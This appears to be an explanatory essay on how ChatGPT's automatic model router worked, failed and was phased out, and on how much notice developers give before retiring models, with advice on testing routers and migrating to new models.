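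When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it introduced automatic routing to hundreds of millions of people. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, on which responses people preferred, and on when they switched models themselves. The last two signals have the same weakness as satisfaction ratings, because a user who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to switch.

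GPT-5's router broke on the first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. A faulty router can cause this even when neither model has changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of requests are hard, and that the fast model fails on 50% of those while the reasoning model fails on 10%. A router that wrongly sends 20% of the hard requests to the fast model adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and one that sends all of them there adds 4 points. Testing the two models separately would not reveal either routing error, so a customer with a router should regularly send known hard requests through the whole system and record which model answers.

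OpenAI adjusted how the router chose models, promised to show which model was answering, and made it easier to ask for more thinking. According to The Decoder, some users suspected that the router was really meant to send expensive requests to cheaper models. Goldman (2025) nevertheless wrote in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that routing might be the future of AI.

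OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the faster GPT-5 Instant, judged from evaluations that it now handled these conversations just as well as the reasoning model, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. The release note announcing the change gives no figures.

OpenAI has since handed the choice back to users for most requests. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users in March 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a single model would give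 both quick and slow answers on the Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how much it thinks.

By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that the Instant setting no longer switched to more reasoning for complex requests from Plus and Pro users, even if they asked it to "think harder", though ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* states that business customers can still have extra reasoning added automatically. Usage limits can also change the model. A subscriber to the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort, so somebody who tested GPT-6 Pro may finish a project on GPT-5.6.

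### When the old model disappears

A staged switch requires the old model to stay available, and its developer decides for how long. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) compares how much notice developers promise before retiring a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Google publishes the earliest date a model might be shut down.

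Consumers can get less notice. Willison reported that OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after complaints, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on January 29, 2026, 15 days before it took effect, although businesses could still use the model through the API.

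Most developers in Kim's study switched too late to compare the models. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model or service, and estimated that 82% were made after the shutdown. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, for which developers had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, for which they had a year.

Longer notice probably helps, but that contrast exaggerates the effect. The Assistants API was an interface rather than a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Users of an older OpenAI vision model had six months' notice, and 97% of the changes still came late. A late change doesn't always mean a broken product, since only 40% of the genuine late changes were clearly repairs to a working service. Some of the others were in applications nobody was actively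 using.

Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Some programmers will have tested without saying so, but many seem to have just replaced the model's name. Some failures were easy to miss. One application that identified dog breeds hid the error caused by the retired model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Sixty days' notice is enough for a careful switch if the customer starts at once. Two weeks for prompts, one for shadowing and four for a gradual rollout take 49 days, leaving 11 days when the customer can still return to the old model. A team that reads the notice three weeks late won't have time for all three steps. Customers can't run new requests through the old model after the shutdown, so they should save a broad sample of its answers beforehand.

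A model from another company can serve as a fallback, but only if the customer has tested it as carefully as the candidate. In Kim's data, 16% of the changes that named a new model added a second provider alongside the first. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has a more dependable fallback, because it can keep the old model's parameters and the software that runs them for as long as it likes.
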